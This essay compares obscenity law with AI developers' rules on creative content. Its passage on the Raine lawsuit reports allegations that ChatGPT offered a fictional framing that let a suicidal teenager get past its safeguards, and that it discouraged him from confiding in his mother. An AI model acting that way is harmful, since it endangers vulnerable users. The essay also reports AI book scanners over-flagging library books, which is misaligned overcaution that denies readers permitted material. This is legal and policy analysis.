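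Justice Stevens pointed out that reasonable people often disagree about art, and that the Court had not told jurors how to handle such disagreement. A juror might well decide that the many people who see no value in a book are more reasonable than the few who admire it. Stevens would have protected any work in which *some* reasonable people could find serious value. Justice Blackmun thought the majority's test already did this. His reading fits what the majority wrote about minority views, but a juror who hears only the phrase "a reasonable person" could easily miss it.

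### A judge listens to 2 Live Crew

In 1990, the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, warned record shops that they faced arrest if they sold *As Nasty As They Wanna Be*, an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew. Most took it off the shelves. The group sued, asking a federal court to declare the album not obscene, and Judge Jose Gonzalez heard the case without a jury.

The sheriff offered no evidence except the tape. The group's side called four expert witnesses, including a psychologist and two music critics. According to LSD.Law, a study aid for law students, one critic testified that the album was musically innovative. A Rhodes scholar explained that the lyrics used boasting and call and response, which are established forms in African American oral tradition.

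Gonzalez ruled that the album was obscene. It was the first musical recording that a federal court had found obscene, according to the law review note *Constitutional Law*. The Seattle Times' *Judge's Opinion In 2 Live Crew Case* (1990), a condensed text of the ruling, gives his reasoning. He based his account of community standards on his own experience, having lived in Broward County since 1958 and worked in nearby counties. He listed the sexual acts in the lyrics and concluded that the album appealed to "the loins" rather than the mind. The group's members had testified that they meant no political message, so he did not credit them with one.

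Two days later, police arrested a shop owner, Charles Freeman, who had sold the album to an undercover detective. That October, one Broward County jury convicted Freeman, and another acquitted members of the group who had performed songs from the album at a local club.

A federal appeal court unanimously reversed Gonzalez's ruling in 1992. It was willing to assume that Gonzalez, as a long-standing resident, knew what his neighbours found offensive, but not that he knew enough about music to assess a rap album. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Luke Records v. Navarro (11th Cir.) (1992)* quotes the judges, who did not accept that he could determine that the album had no artistic value "simply by listening to this musical work".

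The appeal judges ruled against the sheriff because he had to prove that the album lacked serious value and had not answered the only expert evidence in the case, which was that it had some. If he had found a critic to testify against the album, he might have won. The judges did not hold that the album was good, or even that it was art, so the encyclopedia overstates the decision when it also says that it stands for the principle that music has serious artistic value.

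### British and Canadian alternatives

Britain's Obscene Publications Act 1959 kept Hicklin's phrase "deprave and corrupt" but required the jury to consider the work as a whole and the people likely to read it. It also created a defence of public good. Even if a book would tend to corrupt its readers, the publisher is not guilty if publication is justified in the interests of science, literature, art or learning, or of other objects of general concern. Both sides may call experts to testify on the book's merits.

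Prosecutors tested the Act in 1960 by charging Penguin Books over a cheap paperback of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, about an affair between a baronet's wife and his gamekeeper. The prosecutor, Mervyn Griffith-Jones, told the jurors how many times each swear word appeared and asked whether they would wish their wives or servants to read the book. The defence called 35 witnesses, including E. M. Forster and a bishop. The jurors, who had read the whole novel, acquitted Penguin. They gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether they thought the book was harmless or that it was harmful but worth publishing.

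The public-good defence is awkward because a publisher must argue first that the book corrupts nobody, and then that its merit justifies any corruption it causes. An appeal court explained the second step in 1968, in a case about the novel *Last Exit to Brooklyn*. It said jurors should estimate how many readers the book would corrupt, how badly, and how much merit it has, and then decide whether publication is for the public good. But there is no common measure for corruption and literary merit. The defence also protects a mediocre novel less than a great one, even if the mediocre novel does no more harm.

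Canada's Supreme Court avoided ranking works by quality in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). John Robin Sharpe was charged, partly over stories he had written, under a law on sexual material involving minors. AI developers bar such material whatever its merit, but the law then had a defence of "artistic merit". The judges decided that this defence covered any work that people could reasonably view as art, however crude or immature. They declined to require that the work also meet community standards. They said trial courts should consider the creator's intent, the work's form and content, its links to artistic traditions, expert opinion, and how the creator made and distributed it.

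| Rule | What the court decides about value | Who has to prove it | How good the work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, *Miller* and *Pope* | Whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the whole work | The prosecution must prove that it lacks serious value | Good enough to count as "serious" |
| Britain, 1959 Act | Whether the work's merits justify publishing it despite its tendency to corrupt | The defendant | Good enough to outweigh the harm |
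| Canada, *Sharpe* | Whether people could reasonably view the work as art | The prosecution, once the defendant has pointed to some evidence of art | No minimum |

At his new trial in 2002, Sharpe was acquitted over the stories and convicted over photographs. Parliament rewrote the defence in 2005. A defendant must now have a legitimate purpose, such as art, and the material must not pose an undue risk of harm to minors. The court's definition of art was sound, but the fact that a work is art was never evidence that it is harmless, and the new defence tests for harm separately.

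### A good work can endorse evil

Artistic value is also a poor guide to whether a work endorses harm. Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* (1935), a film of a Nazi party rally, glorifies Hitler throughout, and film-makers still study its camera work. A bad limerick may have no literary value without endorsing anything.

| Work | Serious artistic value? | Does it endorse harm? |
|---|---|---|
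| Browning's "My Last Duchess" | Yes | No |
| *Triumph of the Will* | Many critics think so | Yes |
| A clumsy limerick about a vicar who falls off his bicycle | No | No |
| A recruitment pamphlet for ISIS | No | Yes |

In 1959 the Supreme Court had to separate a film's value from what it endorsed, after New York refused a licence to a French film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The state objected that the film presented adultery as acceptable. The Court ruled that the First Amendment protects the opinion that adultery is sometimes right, just as it protects opinions about socialism or taxes. New York had probably understood the film correctly, but it could not ban the film for expressing that opinion.

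The argument over 2 Live Crew got confused partly because people tried to settle at once whether the album had artistic value and whether it endorsed contempt for women. Henry Louis Gates Jr., a literary scholar who testified for the group at its criminal trial, heard the lyrics as a parody of racist stereotypes about black men's sexuality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw also opposed the prosecution, but she thought the joke, if it was one, came at the expense of black women. The album could have serious value as parody and still encourage listeners to despise women. Whether a work as a whole endorses such contempt depends on the feelings it encourages toward real people, and a critic can assess that without judging the work's quality.

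### Who is the judge to say?

Justice Scalia voted with the majority in *Pope* but thought courts could not assess literary or artistic value objectively. He wrote that accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in "the replication of a soup can", and concluded that litigating about taste is as useless as arguing about it.

The Court's history supports him. Before *Miller*, the justices could not agree on a definition of obscenity, so they reversed a conviction whenever five of them, each applying a personal test, thought the material deserved protection. They decided 31 cases this way. The majority in *Miller* complained that this had made the Court an "unreviewable board of censorship" for all fifty states. Justice Brennan, who had written the main opinions in *Roth* and *Memoirs*, dissented in *Miller*, having given up hope that anyone could define obscenity clearly enough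 to give booksellers fair warning.

One reply is to ask whether a work is art, as the Canadian court did, instead of how good it is. A judge can usually recognise a poem without being able to assess its quality. This doesn't settle the case of the soup can, since people also disagree about what counts as art. But those disagreements are rarer than disagreements about quality, and a court can resolve them in the artist's favour.

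Expert witnesses also help, though less than their supporters think. They can tell a judge that boasting is a convention of the genre, which is a fact rather than an opinion about the album. But when a work's legal protection depends on its merit, they have a reason to exaggerate that merit. At the Chatterley trial, the critic Richard Hoggart called Lawrence's novel puritanical, which is true, though not in the sense most readers would expect.

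Stevens proposed protecting any work in which some reasonable people could find value, which would leave almost no role for the judge's own taste. Scalia replied that somebody can find value in anything, so the test would never condemn a work. This objection is serious if obscenity law is meant to ban some works. It has much less force for a chatbot or a platform, which can refuse to rank works by taste and still have separate rules for threats, instructions and private details, such as a neighbour's address, that apply regardless of the work's quality.

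### Schools that asked AI about their books

School libraries are a good test of these ideas because the books already exist and anyone can read them in full. American law allows states to keep minors from some sexual material that adults may read. Many states still protect books with serious value for minors, but some have passed laws removing this protection.

A 2023 Iowa law required school library books to be age-appropriate and excluded any with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) describes how Mason City's schools responded. Administrators thought they had no time to read the books before term began. The assistant superintendent took about 50 titles that other districts had often banned and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act. ChatGPT answered yes for 19. The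 assistant superintendent checked those against a website run by parents who review books, and the district removed them.

The list included *Beloved*, *The Color Purple*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *An American Tragedy*. The Boston jury had convicted Friede over the last of these 94 years earlier, after hearing only some of it. Mason City gave ChatGPT less to go on, since it supplied only titles.

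A better AI system would not have stopped the district from removing these books. The question about sex acts came almost word for word from the statute, and the superintendent told Pendharkar that the state "doesn't care about the educational value of these books". Even if a committee had voted to keep *Beloved*, the district would have risked breaking the law. A model that answered the question perfectly would have applied a bad rule more thoroughly, which might have led to the removal of more than 19 books.

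An AI system can read an entire novel without judging it as a whole. The New Braunfels school district in Texas has used a scanner from a company called BookmarkED. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* quotes a November 2025 email in which a district librarian complained that the tool seemed to flag more books each time. Staff had agreed to count objectionable content only if it ran through the whole book, but as far as the librarian could tell, the scanner flagged a book "if it has any content at all". The district has removed more than 1,400 books, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project, though it is not clear how many the scanner had flagged.

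Campaigners use similar tools to prepare complaints. BLOCKADE sends books to commercial AI models and scores each book using a list of about 300 words with individual severity ratings, much as Griffith-Jones did by hand in 1960. The program's instructions also define educational inappropriateness as "content offensive to conservative values" and tell the model not to explain its decisions, so nobody can check them.

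Utah law automatically treats some depictions of sex as having no serious value for minors. Brooke Stephens, an activist who uses AI to look for such passages, found that it "generally errs on the side of over-application". Her criticism is more credible because she wants the books that contain them removed.

Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) reported that a school in Greater Manchester drew up a list in November 2025 of more than 130 library books with allegedly inappropriate content. The school seems to have used AI to supply the reasons, since it admitted in a document that AI had generated the categorisation of the books, which it considered "broadly accurate". Some of the reasons may accurately describe what a book is about, but they don't justify removing it. The entry for *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race* reads "race, discrimination",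 and the one for *The Notebook* cites "enduring love and memory loss".

The admission doesn't show that AI chose the books. The school told The Mill that it did not recognise the librarian's version of events. According to Vibe 107.6, the school also denied banning any books and said it had moved them into "age-appropriate categories".

The wording of a prompt can determine whether an AI system condemns or defends a book. In August 2026, Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, announced plans to lower the performance ratings of schools that break a state law on library books (Serrano, 2026, *Dan Patrick*). Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, writes that Patrick also threatened the funding of districts that held any of 2,266 books on a mostly AI-generated list. Stroshane, who writes for the American Library Association, asked ChatGPT to summarise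 the educational merits of books on the list, and it produced a defence of even the ones Patrick objected to most strongly.

Stroshane calls this prompt objective, but it is as loaded as the ones it was meant to counter, because a request for a book's merits presupposes that it has some. A chatbot could probably describe educational merits in almost any book. The exercise is good evidence that a chatbot will argue whichever side it is given, so its answers are a poor guide to the books.

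Stroshane's stronger recommendation is that a committee of teachers and librarians with access to the full text decide any case where AI finds no educational value. AI could help the committee by listing every disputed passage with its page number, explaining its role in the story and setting out critics' arguments for and against the book. The committee would also need a rule for doubtful cases. Stroshane wants errors to favour access. Florida's school librarians, however, are trained to "err on the side of caution", as Mack (2026) reminded the state's superintendents in *District Responsibility for the Selection, Review, and Maintenance of School Library*. That instruction makes doubt about a book's value count against the book, whereas in an obscenity trial such doubt helps the defendant.

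### A request is not yet a work

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to write a sexually explicit scene between two adults for a novel. A court would weigh the scene as part of the whole novel, but the chatbot has no finished novel to read. Asking whether the work has serious value is pointless at this stage, because the answer depends largely on how well the chatbot writes the scene.

The chatbot can still ask a modified version of the Canadian question, which is whether someone could reasonably want this for a work of art. Most requests for fiction pass easily. The chatbot can then look at the details that bear on harm, as it would with the verse about the neighbour. OpenAI's Model Spec has an exception for artistic contexts. A developer that adopts such an exception should not reserve it for good writers, because beginners write most bad poems and need the help more than established novelists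 do.

Fine writing should not excuse anything other than obscenity. Serious value is a complete defence to an obscenity charge because the alleged harm is the work's effect on its audience's morals, which art may be entitled to disturb, but that reason doesn't apply to operational detail.

A chatbot should know the genre better than Judge Gonzalez did. It has learned from a great deal of criticism and can explain, if asked, why horror writers linger on wounds or why rappers boast. It is harder to get it to use that knowledge before it refuses a request. If it judges the request by what most people would think, it may repeat the mistake of the Illinois juries and treat an unpopular genre as a worthless one. It can partly avoid this by asking what the genre's regular readers would make of the scene. That won't help with fans who enjoy the genre for bad reasons, but their enjoyment is a question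 about endorsement or harm rather than artistic value.

The legal comparison also fails because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. A company that declines to write erotica is no more a censor than a publisher that only prints cookery books, and its refusal harms the novelist much less than a criminal trial harmed Freeman. A company may therefore be stricter about sex than *Miller* allows a state to be. But if a chatbot declines because its maker doesn't offer explicit material, it should give that as the reason. It has no grounds for calling the scene gratuitous before the scene has been written.

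## Harms that a fictional setting does not remove

Enough artistic merit can make a sexual novel lawful in the United States, but it doesn't make a bomb recipe in that novel any less useful to a bomber. A chatbot or a moderator can test whether a creative frame makes a difference by asking whether the harm would remain without it.

Harmful instructions remain harmful in a work of fiction, even when readers know it is fiction. A fictional setting can remove other concerns. For example, a song verse about a man left on the kerb would alarm people who found it without its tune or title, because it would look like a real confession. People who know it is a song do not have that worry.

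### Instructions in a character's mouth

The boaster in variant (c) made the gun himself, and his verse might continue like this:

> Three nights in the shed with the radio loud,
> It's ugly and heavy, it's mine, and I'm proud.

Suppose a chatbot writes a song about a man who builds a gun. The listener only needs to learn that he worked at night, covered the noise and is vain about the result, so the song leaves out what he used and how he put it together. The chatbot can check its draft by imagining a reader who only wants to build the gun, and it should cut anything that reader could use.

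Some readers copy methods they find in fiction. Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) explains how its assassin gets a British passport in a false name. The method worked, and criminals went on using it for decades. Forsyth hadn't invented it, so some of them would have learned it elsewhere, but a bestseller spreads a method to far more people than word of mouth does.

James Perry bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, followed many of its instructions and murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. The author had reportedly first written it as a crime novel, but the publisher, Paladin Press, wanted a manual. When the victims' families sued, a federal appeal court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin from the lawsuit, and the company later settled. The ruling relied on Paladin's concession, made for that stage of the case, that it had intended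 to help criminals. The judges doubted that anyone could prove such intent against an ordinary novelist or film-maker. Intent matters when a court assigns blame, but Perry could have followed the same instructions in a novel.

Accurate detail isn't always operational detail, though. In 1977, a nurse at a London hospital recognised thallium poisoning in a child whose illness had baffled the doctors, because she was reading Agatha Christie's *The Pale Horse*, which describes the symptoms. Knowing the symptoms isn't enough to poison someone. A chatbot that removed every accurate sentence about poison would make many detective stories worse while preventing very few murders.

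### Real people in invented stories

Fiction can stop readers from believing something false about a real person. It does much less to protect that person from humiliation, and it doesn't conceal their address if the story includes it.

In 1983, the magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell recalled drunken incest with his mother. A jury found that nobody could take it as fact but still awarded Falwell damages for his distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988 without denying that he was distressed. It protected the joke because he was a public figure, and because judges who punished outrageous satire would have to punish many political cartoons.

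A novelist has less legal protection if readers can recognise a private person in a character and believe what the novel says about them. Gwen Davis Mitchell attended a nude therapy session run by a California psychologist, Paul Bindrim, and then wrote a novel about a therapist who held similar sessions. She changed the character's name and appearance, but a California appeal court still upheld damages for Bindrim in 1979, partly because people who knew his sessions could tell who the character was. Changing a real person's name is therefore a good start for a chatbot, but it achieves little if the user keeps other identifying details, such as the person's job, street and limp.

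The harm is clearest when the victim is a private person and the story is sexual. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for an explicit story about a named adult teacher and passes it round the school. Everybody knows it is invented, but the teacher still has to teach pupils who may have read it. Since May 2025, US federal law has generally made it a crime to publish realistic AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The law doesn't cover written stories, but the same reasoning applies to them. A chatbot should refuse to write such a story, even if the pupil calls it a parody.

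Violent fiction can still include real people. Hilary Mantel's short story "The Assassination of Margaret Thatcher" (2014) imagines a gunman preparing to shoot the prime minister. Lord Bell, a former adviser to Thatcher, suggested that the police should investigate Mantel. But Thatcher had died the year before, so the story couldn't put her in danger, and readers were used to seeing her in satire. The neighbour in variant (b), by contrast, is a living private individual, and the verse would say where he lives.

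### Sexual content involving minors

The law sometimes disregards artistic value. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, sold an undercover police officer two films that showed the sexual abuse of children. A jury acquitted him of obscenity but convicted him under a New York law that banned such films whether or not they were obscene. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982).

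The justices gave two reasons for linking the sale of such films to the abuse itself. A film is a permanent record, so the child suffers again as it circulates. Sales also give people a financial motive to make more. Neither reason depends on how good the film is, and a director's serious artistic purpose does not reduce the child's suffering. The justices added that a film-maker who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

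In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones. The US Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The statute applied to images that were not obscene, and a single explicit scene could make a film illegal regardless of its value as a whole. The majority observed that teenage sexuality had been a theme in art for centuries. The government could not rely on *Ferber*, because the reasoning in that case depended on a real victim. According to EBSCO's summary of the ruling, the risk that paedophiles would misuse the images could not justify the ban, since people can misuse almost any form of expression.

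The government had also warned that abusers would escape conviction by claiming that real images were fake. The majority thought the government could not ban lawful images just to make unlawful ones easier to prosecute. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but said the government might have a stronger case if technology ever made such prosecutions impossible.

Image generators have weakened the assumption that a computer-generated image involves no real child. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to more than 1,000 suspected images of child abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Users can also generate an image from a photograph of a child they know.

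Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with a new statute in 2003. Federal law now works roughly like this:

| Material | Position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| A photograph or film of the abuse of a real child | Illegal, whatever its artistic value |
| A sexual image altered to show an identifiable child | Illegal, and several appeal courts have upheld the ban |
| A realistic AI-generated image of a child who doesn't exist | Illegal if obscene. The 2003 statute also has a wider ban, which may conflict with *Ashcroft* |
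| A drawing | Illegal if obscene |
| A written story | Illegal to distribute if obscene |

In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin let prosecutors proceed with charges against a man for making and sending obscene AI-generated images of minors. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. The government appealed. Most states have passed laws against such images, and Britain has treated realistic computer-made ones like photographs since 1994.

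AI developers go further than *Ashcroft* and bar all sexual content involving minors, including written fiction. Asking whether the fictional setting removes the harm doesn't fully justify this, since no child is harmed in producing a story about an invented one. But a company has good reasons for a simple rule. Realistic images waste the time of police who are looking for real children, and abusers can show sexual material to a child to make abuse seem normal. The rule does restrict literature, as the *Ashcroft* majority would have pointed out, but it restricts much less if developers apply it only to sexual depiction. An AI system should still help a survivor writing a novel about her childhood with non-sexual scenes, such as the silence at breakfast, the aunt who guessed, and the trial.

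### A crisis presented as a story

A person in danger may talk about a character instead of himself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the *First Amended Complaint* sets out their allegations and quotes the chats at length.

The lawyers allege that ChatGPT brought up fiction first. When Adam asked about suicide methods, it offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it did not answer at first and gave him crisis resources. He then said he was building a character, and it answered. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT had taught him how to get round its safeguards.

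They also argue that ChatGPT had ample reason to doubt him. He had already told it that he was suicidal. Over the whole period, by their count, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. Much of what they object to had no fictional frame. For example, they allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

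OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it. Its lawyers also say he disguised his intentions, including by claiming to write about a character, and broke the terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

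OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

Both sides say that Adam claimed to be writing a character, but they disagree about who was responsible for what followed. The answer he received was equally dangerous to him whether or not the character existed. A chatbot that judged its answer by what a reader in crisis could do with it would have withheld the information from both Adam and a professional novelist. The novelist's book would have lost very little, because a reader can understand a character's despair, and his family's grief, without learning a method.

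That doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable. A court would also have to consider Adam's history, what he learned elsewhere and the rest of the conversations. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' case is one of them. The plaintiffs rely on traditional product liability, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their case therefore depends largely on whether ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, and they don't need to prove that anyone meant harm.

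The litigation could last for years. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits might grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge had only begun to plan the proceedings, so no jury had yet weighed the two accounts.

### Honest writers of dark fiction

People sometimes use a creative frame as a pretext to get something a chatbot would otherwise refuse. If a developer responds by making its chatbot treat dark stories as suspect, this affects everyone who writes them. Crime novelists, survivors of abuse and teenagers who like gloomy poems can't prove they are honest, because a liar could give the same answers to any question about the plot. Some write about violence because it happened to them, and they may find it particularly hurtful to be treated as suspects.

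A chatbot can avoid most of this by judging its output instead of the user's motives. The gun-maker's verse is harmless without the method and dangerous with it, whether or not the user was lying about the song. Even an honest songwriter will release the song, and strangers will hear it. The chatbot can write the same verse, without the method, for honest and dishonest users and accuse neither. The Raines allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to assume that users had the best intentions. That assumption is kind to novelists, and it would also be safe if the chatbot never gave a dangerous answer because a user's intentions seemed good.

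An honest writer still loses some help, since a novelist who wants a gunsmith to find her book convincing will have to research the details elsewhere. A story with no dangerous content may also come from someone in danger, and in that case the chatbot should ask how he is. Developers apply stricter rules to users under 18 partly for this reason.

The chatbot should ask that question because of what the user has said about himself, or signs such as a change from "she" to "I", not because the story is bleak. A novelist can answer in a few seconds and go back to her chapter. If the chatbot asked again in every chapter, she would reasonably conclude that it was ignoring her answer.

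### A speech that persuades outside the novel

When a text is dangerous because it is persuasive, it is unclear whether a fictional setting removes the harm. A fascist leader's speech that has to win over a crowd in a novel may also win over people who read it without the rest of the book. But a speech does less on its own than a set of instructions, because a listener has to agree with it first. A good novel can also show what happens to people who agree, so the fictional setting removes some of the harm as long as the speech is read as part of the novel.

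Propagandists have taken speeches out of fiction and presented them as fact. Hermann Goedsche's novel *Biarritz* (1868) has a scene in which Jewish leaders meet in a Prague cemetery and plot to rule the world. Within a few years, antisemites were reprinting it as a record of real events. The forger of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which the Nazis later used as propaganda, took much of the text from a French satire by Maurice Joly. Joly had attacked Napoleon III by giving Machiavelli cynical speeches about deceiving the public, and the forger attributed those speeches to Jewish conspirators.

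Goedsche was an antisemite, and his scene endorsed hatred from the start. Joly's book is the more uncomfortable example because it condemned the speaker, yet a forger could use his speeches anyway. Joly was still justified in writing it, since the forger could have found cynical speeches elsewhere, and a rule against persuasive villains would also prohibit Milton's Satan.

Tying the speech to an invented country makes it hard to reuse, but a novelist writing about Berlin in 1932 can't do that, because the speaker would have attacked real Jews. The chatbot can then consider how useful the speech would be to an extremist recruiter today. Real Nazi speeches are easy to find, so an imitation full of Weimar ministers and war reparations would give him almost nothing new. A speech about this year's migrants in a named town would be much more useful to him, especially if it were short enough to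 post online.

The chatbot can also write the scene from within the crowd, so that the speech reaches the reader in pieces. A heckler might interrupt, or a woman near the back might work out that the promised jobs don't add up. This often makes a better scene, and it makes the speech harder to extract, though anyone could still join the pieces together. Some chapters need the whole speech, and sensible people could disagree about whether a chatbot should write one that names a living minority. The decision is easier if the user comes back for ten more versions, each for a different age group. The chatbot should refuse, because no novel needs those.

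## The written rules AI developers apply to creative content

AI developers publish rules on which offensive creative work their models may write. OpenAI's rules are unusually detailed, and small differences in wording can determine whether ChatGPT may write a convincing villain.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts risky content into tiers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later revision about teenagers in December 2025 and another in August 2026 that also covers false premises, but they list no changes to the tiers. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

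Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody, including companies that build apps on OpenAI's models, can switch off a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can change a "system" rule, for instance to suit a user's age. Guidelines have the least authority, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

### What art excuses and what it doesn't

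Sexual content involving minors is the only kind of content OpenAI prohibits in all circumstances. If a user asks for a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher, the model should refuse, though it can instead offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. It may also discuss abuse in non-graphic terms for education or in someone's account of what happened to them. This allows it to help a survivor with her novel, but OpenAI wants a factual tone in such cases, which suits a health lesson better than fiction.

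The next tier is restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and private details about people. Models may not produce it in any context, artistic or otherwise. In OpenAI's example, a model may name the chemical components of methamphetamine and describe the drug's dangers, but may not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations. A novelist writing about a drug chemist rarely needs those details.

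OpenAI classes erotica and extreme gore as sensitive content, which its models may produce in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply is a story that stops short of explicit detail. So asking for a story does not by itself create an artistic context, and OpenAI doesn't explain what would. A model might reasonably treat a scene from a developed novel differently from a story whose only purpose is arousal. But it would then have to judge the artistic purpose of something it hasn't written yet, whereas courts applying *Miller* judge works that already exist.

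OpenAI lets its models translate or correct restricted and sensitive text that a user pastes in, but they may not add to it or fetch the text themselves from a title or link. A novelist who has drafted an explicit scene can have the model polish it, while a beginner who can't get the scene started may get a tamer version than she asked for. The rule makes sense for bomb recipes, where the model could add dangerous information, but less sense for a love scene between adults, where an added paragraph would contain none.

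### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI said in the Spec that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He told critics that OpenAI was not the world's moral police, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

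OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's sexually explicit chat feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

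Those concerns are mostly about people who become attached to a chatbot that flirts with them. They apply much less to a chatbot that writes a love scene between two characters in a novel. OpenAI could allow explicit fiction without allowing erotic conversation, although users would test the boundary by making themselves one of the characters.

### Whether a villain may praise his own cause

The Spec's rule on extremism forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". Models may discuss extremism critically or factually, in contexts such as news reporting, history and education. The rule on hate covers slurs, insults and dehumanising language about protected groups, such as races and religions. A model may depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts", as long as it doesn't endorse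 it. Both are root rules, and neither mentions art, although the rule on erotica and gore does.

If a model reads these rules literally, they create a problem for a novelist who wants a fascist leader to win over a crowd. The leader's speech praises a violent agenda, and it is neither a discussion of extremism nor objective in its point of view. The rule on hate would cause similar trouble for *Huckleberry Finn*, because Huck uses a slur in the steamboat scene and narrates the whole book, so no objective voice corrects him.

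One of OpenAI's examples suggests that the criticism has to be explicit. A user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time. This standard is sensible for a history lesson, especially when the user has asked for the explanation, but in a novel it would require the author to keep interrupting a villain's dialogue to say that he is wrong.

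The Spec also has a general rule that models should respect the letter and spirit of instructions, which may allow the speech. Models should consider "the underlying intent and context" as well as the literal wording, according to a copy of the December 2025 text on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The rule on extremism presumably exists to stop OpenAI's models from helping violent movements, and a speech for an invented party in an invented country doesn't help any such movement. OpenAI also tells its models never to refuse unless the rules require it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to users' freedom to "explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions.

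A strict reader could reply that OpenAI left out art deliberately, because it made an exception for art in its rule on gore. The omission may just be a habit, though. OpenAI's post on community safety lists factual, historical, educational and preventive reasons for asking about violence as acceptable, and it also leaves out art. The strict reader could also argue that the model should "default to inaction" if two root principles conflict, so a model that thought the letter and the spirit were in conflict would decline to write the speech. The novelist couldn't persuade it otherwise, because models are not supposed to let users' arguments change how they interpret higher-level rules.

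The case for writing the speech is still stronger, because reading a rule in light of its purpose doesn't create a conflict between rules, and OpenAI is very unlikely to want to prevent novels about fascism. But sensible readers could disagree, and two versions of ChatGPT could apply the rules differently. OpenAI could resolve this by adding "artistic" to the contexts in both rules.

That wouldn't help recruiters much, because the word "aids" would still cover them. Unlike "praises" and "endorses", which describe a text's attitude, "aids" depends on what people can do with the text. A speech that would work unchanged as a leaflet for a real group aids that group, even if a fictional character delivers it. This is also why a disclaimer doesn't make the ISIS pamphlet acceptable.

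### When the user reveals what he wants

OpenAI uses "endorsement" in another sense in its rule on illicit behaviour. If a user says he means to break the law, the model should refuse even information it would give to someone else, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement" of his plan, whatever attitude the text itself expressed. For example, the model should give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who only asks for it, but not to one who says he is building the bomb and wants to know how much explosive to buy, even though the formula is in school geometry books.

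If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should assume the best and comply. OpenAI adds that the model should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In variant (d), the user says only that he will send the boaster's verse to someone, and this rule stops the model from screening him with the obvious question of why. The rule spares honest writers from suspicion. But a songwriter would want to know who the verse was for in order to write it well, and the model could ask for the same reason. If the user then said that the recipient owed him money and needed a fright, the model would have to refuse.

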